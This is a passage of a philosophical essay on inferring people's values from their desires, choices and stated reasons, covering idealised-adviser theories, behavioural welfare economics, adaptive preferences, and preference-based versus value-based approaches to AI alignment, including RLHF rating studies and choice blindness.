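Yudkowsky illustrates the fourth step with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everybody's life with them.

### One adviser, many lives

Velleman argues against Brandt that the same facts can move us differently depending on how we represent them. A miser can think of his savings as a number, or as ten thousand good dinners he never ate. A vivid picture of the dinners might make him less miserly, while an equally accurate picture of old people who ran out of money might make him more so. It is hard to see how Brandt could choose between the pictures without first deciding whether the miser ought to change.

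Brandt also had to explain why his procedure wouldn't condemn harmless desires. If people kept reminding themselves how they came to love Christmas carols or their mothers, they might conceivably love them less. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that such reflection would actually weaken it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this is no distinction, because what would happen is just as hypothetical as what conceivably could. That doesn't seem to follow, since a wine glass would break if we dropped it and a rubber ball wouldn't, even if nobody drops either. But Brandt still has to accept that a man's affection for his mother would be irrational if such reflection did weaken it.

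Railton's adviser has a different problem, because he must compare all the lives the miser could lead. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this is unworkable. Reading about a life may not be enough to know what it is like, so the adviser may have to live it. If he lives one life after another, the earlier ones will affect how the later ones seem. Somebody who has already lived in Paris and Tokyo can't find out what it is like to grow up in an Amish village and know of nothing else. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and then remember them all at once, but we have no idea how he would weigh them or what the shock would do to him. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that people can value things as they do largely because of the limits that the theory removes.

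Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers a choice between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Whichever life someone chooses, they will become a different sort of person and come to value some of what it contains. An adviser comparing the two lives must also have a personality, and a devout adviser may not appreciate what a secular one would. Rosati also doubts that an adviser so unlike us would have any authority over us.

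Railton can reply that the adviser starts out as the person he advises and has to imagine being back in that person's position. We could also imagine several equally well-informed versions of the miser. If they all tell him to buy a heater, he should probably buy one. If some recommend life in a monastery and others life on a vineyard, perhaps neither life is better for him. This seems reasonable, but it means the theory may give people no guidance on the choices that trouble them most.

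The distance between a person and the adviser is even greater in Yudkowsky's scheme. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a certain grid of cells will evolve. It is hard to say which of the scientist's concerns the hunter would have if he "knew more". Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and admits that Fred would need years of education to answer a question about computer code. But he thinks Fred already has some relevant wishes, since Fred wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he has never seen a paperclip.

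### Why repair the watch?

David Enoch argues that people who believe that desires make things good have no reason to idealise those desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument, which uses the example of a watch. We put a new battery in a watch because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, we would have no such reason to change the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to correct the miser's desires if they are meant to track what is good for him, but if they determine what is good for him, it is hard to see what we would be correcting. Enoch suspects that idealisers adjust the procedure until it gives answers they already believe.

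Sobel replies that we give people information so that they can respond to what an option is really like. He compares this to finding out which ice cream somebody likes best. We might ask her to rinse her mouth between flavours and taste them in a different order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. We can do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer.

This is a good defence of correcting mistakes of fact. A woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable, wants a happy marriage that she can't have with him. But the proposals often change more than what a person knows. Harsanyi needs to know which states of mind suit rational choice. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. The machine would work out what Fred would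 want with less hatred, and conclude that helping him doesn't include killing Steve. If Fred had hoped to become more ruthless, the same step could have removed his scruples. Yudkowsky wants the machine to include social influences that contribute to "niceness", so here he seems to rely on his own view of what is good.

Enoch's charge is much less troubling for somebody who accepts the guise of the good and thinks that some things really are good. This person idealises to make judgments about the good more accurate, as one repairs a watch to make it tell the right time. But then no procedure can guarantee the right answer. The miser could know everything, picture it vividly and still be wrong about money, so the helper would need some independent view of what money is worth.

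In *On the limits of idealized values*, by contrast, Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation provides a privileged standard. He argues that people can choose how much authority to give to hypothetical versions of themselves, and that they partly have to create themselves. If he is right, the miser may have no fully settled values for even the best observer to discover.

### Going by choices alone

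Economists who study biases have tried to judge what makes people better off without judging their ends. Infante and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment on students and coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and the median student valued the mug at $3.12. Others received a mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is too high or too low.

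*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that doesn't require us to decide which of a person's conflicting choices is right. One option is unambiguously better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. The mug is then better for her than $2 and worse than $8. Her choices between the mug and $5 conflict, so the rule doesn't rank the two options.

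The rule has the advantage that its rankings never form a circle. If cake were unambiguously better than fruit, fruit than crackers, and crackers than cake, a person offered all three could not choose any of them. But the rule often leaves options unranked. The woman who picks cake on 73 evenings out of 100 picks fruit on the other 27, so if we treat her as willing to choose either, the rule can't rank them.

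Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude some choices from the evidence. Bernheim later explained which ones, using the example of Norma, who likes bananas best and prefers apples to pears. She can choose a yellow box, which contains pears, or a red box, which contains apples. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Bernheim would disregard this choice because she misunderstood what she was choosing. He would not overrule her preference for apples over pears, because that is a judgement about something she wants for its own sake. He thinks an economist who disagrees with such a judgement merely has a different opinion about what makes a good life.

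So Bernheim corrects mistakes of fact but not mistakes about ends, which means he would not correct the miser. He also does not assume that people with a present bias are wrong whenever they choose the present. He accepts that addiction is a problem, but suspects that economists who always favour the long run may be "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". This is a fair warning, but someone who regrets working too much also thinks she made a mistake about ends.

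It is less clear why choices should have this authority. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices may guide us simply "because they are choices". That sounds right when we are asking whether to let the student decide for herself, but less so when somebody else has to decide for her. Bernheim later answers that people seek to benefit themselves when they choose. This assumes more than the guise of the good, which doesn't require people to see their acts as good *for themselves*. It is also false of anyone who takes the small apple out of politeness.

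### Is there a rational person inside?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hope to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In practice, this means working out what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

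They imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently, the cream cake or the fruit. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts settle which is better, he will choose it wherever it is on the counter. But they may not settle it. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he follows it. Correcting all of Joe's errors therefore needn't reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit, and if we insisted that SuperReasoner have one, he might have to make it up.

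This is convincing about the cake, but it doesn't show that people's mistakes never hide an underlying preference. Infante and colleagues accept that customers who pay more than they need to for the same electricity would rather pay less. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also argues that economists don't need the inner agent if they ask what would make a person's attitudes consistent, instead of imagining how a perfect reasoner would think. That may work for many biases, but Joe's attitudes could be made consistent by favouring either cake or fruit.

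Bernheim largely agrees with the critics on this point. He calls "true preferences" fictions, and thinks that people often weigh their experiences only when they have to choose. He is willing to say that neither cake nor fruit is better for Joe, so the objection weakens his rule less than it weakens Thaler and Sunstein's.

### Content with little

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) used the fable to criticise the idea that a society does well when it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting whatever they can't have, a society could satisfy them by offering them very little. Philosophers call wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences.

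Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. Only men could move on to better-paid work such as moulding the bricks. Jayamma didn't protest, and seemed to regard this as the way things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished but didn't think they were until a government programme gave them information. They then began to demand clean water and electricity.

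The women in Andhra Pradesh were partly mistaken about the facts, so any of the idealising procedures could help them. Jayamma is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no ranking of two jobs if she has never been able to choose between them. If somebody began offering her the better job after thirty years and she always turned it down, the rule would rank carrying bricks above it. Heathwood's theory implies that not wanting the better job leaves her with one less frustrated desire. Railton's adviser might see that she would have flourished as a moulder, but he starts with her attitudes. If poverty has shaped them deeply enough, more information may not change them.

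Someone who accepts the guise of the good can say that Jayamma is wrong about what is worth having, but they should first ask whether she undervalues the better job. We can infer from her carrying bricks on purpose that she sees some good in it, such as her wages, but not that she sees no good in moulding bricks. She may think moulding is a much better job and have stopped hoping for it because hoping was painful and useless. In that case she isn't mistaken about ends, and the fault is in what the kiln offers her.

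Not every adapted desire is bad. A man who will never be a concert pianist does well to stop longing to be one. Elster distinguished people who deliberately adjust their desires from those whose desires change without their noticing. A helper who treated all contentment with a modest life as a symptom of deprivation could overrule any monk's choice to live simply.

Nussbaum herself proposes securing people's opportunities, such as being able to eat well and work on equal terms, and letting people choose whether to use them. A person with enough food may still fast. Her list of opportunities depends on a view about what is good for human beings, so it is not neutral. But a mistake in the list does less harm than it would if governments forced people to live by it. For example, an offer of other work could change Jayamma's life if she doesn't really like carrying bricks, and would do her little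 harm if she does.

The same approach suits the miser. A friend can invite him to dinner and tell him he is wasting his life, but shouldn't secretly spend his savings. Yudkowsky holds that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter between human beings, because we are bad at working out what others would want and too inclined to interfere "for their own good". Anyone who overrules the miser may also be the one who is mistaken about ends.

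Offers and arguments aren't always enough, and sometimes a helper has to judge what is good for someone. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers contradict each other, and somebody has to decide which food goes at the front of the cafeteria counter. Refusing to judge can also be a serious failure when the helper is powerful. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway because Fred orders it to, and he sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred.

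The case for interfering is strongest when a mistake would be fatal and the person would quickly agree once they learned the facts, as with the man about to drink petrol. It is much weaker when the person knows the facts, disagrees about what matters, and can change course later. If Jayamma turned down the better job, a helper would still need to know whether she preferred carrying bricks or expected the men to make her life miserable.

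## Asking people for their reasons

If Jayamma turned down the better job, a helper could ask her why. If the guise of the good is true, she saw some good in refusing. People can usually say what they were trying to achieve when they did something on purpose, so Anscombe's question "Why?" is also a way to collect evidence about their values.

Jayamma's answer would help to predict her other choices, because it would separate what she wants from how she tries to get it. If she refused because she is afraid of the men, she might gladly mould bricks at a kiln run by women. If she refused because she likes carrying bricks, she would turn that job down too.

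### Miriam's flu shot

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. She values being vaccinated only because she values not having flu and believes the vaccine will help.

In his account, the value of the shot to her depends on how much she thinks it lowers her chance of catching flu. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching flu this winter is 20% without the vaccine and 8% with it. Her expected loss is 2 without the vaccine and 0.8 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her. If she came to believe she was immune, the shot would be worth nothing to her, though she would dislike flu just as much.

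A different reason would lead to different predictions. If Miriam got the shot only because her employer required it, she might not bother after changing jobs. If she wanted to protect her grandmother, she would presumably want her grandmother to get the shot too.

Knowing people's ends also lets us predict what they will want in situations where nobody has seen them. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as his health.

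De Font-Reaulx argues that a single score for each outcome loses this information. If being vaccinated has a score of 1.2, we can tell that Miriam wants it, and how much, but not that she wants it in order to avoid flu. He thinks a program using inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

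This criticism is right about a bare list of scores but a little unfair to inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method already separates the reward of an act from the value of what it leads to, so a researcher could give flu a reward of −10 and the shot itself a reward of 0. But a reward of 1.2 for the shot would predict the same trip to the clinic. We could try to tell these two explanations apart by watching what Miriam does in a year without flu, or by asking her.

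### Preferences and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly against treating preferences as values. A preference only ranks two options. It may represent a disposition to choose one, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. We can't learn from any of these what the person finds good about the option.

People usually judge options using concepts such as beauty, health and honesty. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", because they describe a thing as well as evaluating it, whereas "better" is "thin". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three steps:

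1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options separately by each concept that matters to her.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgements against one another, as far as she can.
3. **Decide.** She acts on the resulting order of preference, which may have gaps.

The gaps matter because some options are hard to compare. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better, even if she doesn't think they are equally good. If she did, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but it may not. If we had to score each country, we would naturally give both the same score, which could misrepresent her view.

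Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an observer could recover all this from decisions alone. They suggest taking what language models have learned from text about how people use words like "helpful" and building it into a more structured model of how people decide. They also want an AI assistant to meet the standards we would set for a good assistant, instead of satisfying its user's preferences as fully as possible.

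Some of the same researchers have since built a research programme on this criticism. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Such a model could record that someone values honesty *because* it makes trust possible. It should also distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fads, since all three look alike in a record of choices.

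Edelman and colleagues want to use these models in assistants that help people clarify what they care about. If a user asks about healthy living, the assistant might find out that she wants to enjoy being active, so that it doesn't simply try to improve her test results. They also propose uses in content moderation, negotiation between AI systems, markets and regulation. In one scheme, an intermediary would pay companies according to how much they had improved customers' lives, as judged by the customers' own values. Most of these proposals haven't been implemented, and they list "few existing implementations" among the approach's problems.

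They hope to do this without imposing any particular view of a good life, which may be difficult. One of their suggestions is to exclude anything people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth. This works for most people, but not for a miser, who wants money for its own sake. An interviewer would have to accept his answer or keep asking until he gave a more acceptable one.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how researchers who work on aligning AI with human values understand the word "values". They read 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They recommend learning from anthropology, where researchers study values in the communities that hold them, but don't propose a system of their own.

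These figures are probably a fair guide to the papers in the sample, though the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. They are a weaker guide to the field as a whole. The sample consists of papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Papers that build on those works are more likely than most to rely on preferences.

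### Interviewing 500 Americans

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) is the most developed attempt to collect people's reasons. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Asking people for their values in this sense is close to asking what they see as good.

The study recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion wants advice. In another, a parent has a ten-year-old son who won't do his homework. The third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

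GPT-4, a language model, then interviewed the participants about what a chatbot should consider when it answers. If somebody replied with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had lived by it. It then wrote a card listing what the person pays attention to when choosing, and the person could edit the card. Edelman and colleagues report that some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended up with considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience.

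To find out how the values were related, the researchers showed participants three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which somebody moved from one value to another. They asked participants whether this person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They called the result a moral graph. It contained 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

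Even on questions as divisive as abortion, about 97% of participants produced a card. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged a different one wiser.

These results show that people were satisfied, but not that the cards were accurate. The researchers didn't check whether participants chose by these values in their own lives. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive. One way to check would be to have GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories for the opposite changes.

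The method may also lose some of what people think. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Abortion is murder" as a slogan that hides a more personal value. That may be true of some people, but others mean it literally, and a card about trusted mentors leaves out their main reason. Participants also chose values that came from a different question about as often as values from the same question (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that some of them are vague.

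All the participants were American. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer such a model's advice.

### What a rating is evidence of

Companies that train language models mostly collect people's choices rather than their reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a paid rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. A program called a reward model then learns to score each answer so that the scores, put through the formula for noisy rationality, predict the raters' choices.

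The formula is the same as for cake and fruit, but the evidence is different. When Miriam gets a flu shot, she is pursuing something she wants. A rater who compares two answers about flu shots may not want one herself, and she won't fall ill if she picks the worse answer. She picks an answer on purpose, so according to the guise of the good she sees some good in picking it, but that good may just be her pay. We learn about the answers from her judgement that one is better, which is more like a restaurant critic's verdict than a diner's order.

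Asking raters for verdicts has an advantage, because temptation affects verdicts less than it affects what people order. A rater can prefer the answer that recommends fruit while she is eating cake. But she has less reason to be careful than somebody who will act on the answer, and she may be judging by the company's standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise developers for treating judgements about a particular standard as overall preferences. A rater who has to pick the less harmful answer might have wanted the other one for her own purposes.

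A rating does not show why the rater chose an answer. One rater may pick an answer because it is accurate and another may pick the same answer because it is polite, and the data will look the same.

Raters may also be less committed to their choices than the data suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

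One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised this answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen and showed only one of them, so they couldn't compare the two again. In ordinary training nobody swaps the answers and the original choice goes into the data, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing ratings of the same answers only 56% of the time, when chance would give about 50%, which is a more direct sign of a problem with the ratings.

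Wu also trained two small reward models on data in which some of the ratings had been reversed at random. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would easily overlook. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the ratings were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. When half were reversed, the ratings contained no information about quality, and the smaller model tended to give longer answers higher scores. The experiment shows how errors could go unnoticed, but we don't know how many real ratings are wrong in this way.

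### Invented reasons

If people will explain a choice they never made, their explanations of real choices may also be unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Wu reports that they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied it had mattered.

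Wu's method comes from later experiments on choice blindness. In the original study, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and in three of fifteen trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't noticed 70% by the end of the experiment. Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that linguistic comparisons in similar work found no significant difference between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones.

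People are better at noticing swapped answers on subjects they have views about. Wu reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the cases in which experimenters had reversed their answers to moral questions. Some people may notice a swap without mentioning it, a possibility that *Restoring sight in choice blindness* investigates by measuring their pupils. Even so, these results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn people's values just by asking them.

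The stocking experiment is less of a problem than the face experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. This distinction matters because the guise of the good is about what the shopper saw in the stockings. If she said that the pair she chose was softer, she was wrong, because all four pairs were the same. But it may have felt softer to her, perhaps because of its position, and in that case she correctly reported the apparent good. This reply doesn't work for somebody who explains a choice by citing a feature of the face they rejected.

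There is also evidence that people often know a good deal about their choices. Researchers have compared the weight people say they give to each feature of an option, such as price or size, with the weight inferred from their choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports a typical correlation of 0.40 to 0.70 between the two. The studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

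What people say about their ordinary choices is useful evidence, though far from perfect. These studies, however, assume that the weights inferred from choices are the true ones. If somebody says health matters more to her than her shopping suggests, she may be mistaken about what she values, or she may be weak-willed.

Even an invented reason can be evidence of what a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reason can justify an action without having caused it. The shopper who says she chose the stockings for their softness shows that she sees softness as a reason to choose stockings, and we could use this to buy her a better pair. If we want to know what she would endorse rather than what caused her choice, her answer may be better evidence than the choice itself.

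But people can endorse whatever the conversation suggests. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people come to like the swapped option more after defending it. An interviewer who gets the reason slightly wrong may therefore change what the person values. The same could happen with the moral graph, where GPT-4 wrote the cards and people then said how well the cards represented them. People could edit the cards, which helps, but someone who will defend a face they rejected may also accept a flattering account of their values.

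One safeguard is to test a reason against later choices. If Miriam says she got the shot to avoid flu, she should also be interested in other ways of avoiding it. If she turns all of them down without explanation, we should doubt what she told us.

### In defence of preferences

Researchers who rely on preferences can reply that their methods work and that interviews are slow. Klingefjord and colleagues report that their process typically took 15 minutes per person, and they accept that training on ratings has worked for very large models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a basis for economics and other fields. They grant that a compact set of scores is useful in practice, and that reward learning suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

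A program with enough ratings may not need anyone to state their reasons. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that Spotify can predict whether he will like a band he has never heard, using correlations with what he and others have listened to. He doubts that this would work for unprecedented events, such as a new kind of catastrophe, because there would be no earlier choices to compare them with.

Some defenders think nobody has to settle what values are before training a useful system. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, who say their method of learning from feedback is neutral between ethical theories, as long as people can supply enough feedback. They also quote Collin Burns and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that we need not solve "hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe.

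The claim about neutrality is doubtful, because somebody has to decide who gives the feedback and what they should judge. Burns and colleagues' claim is more modest and more plausible. An AI system could presumably do research without causing a disaster even if it had no information about why Miriam got a flu shot, but it would need that information before advising her on whether to have another.
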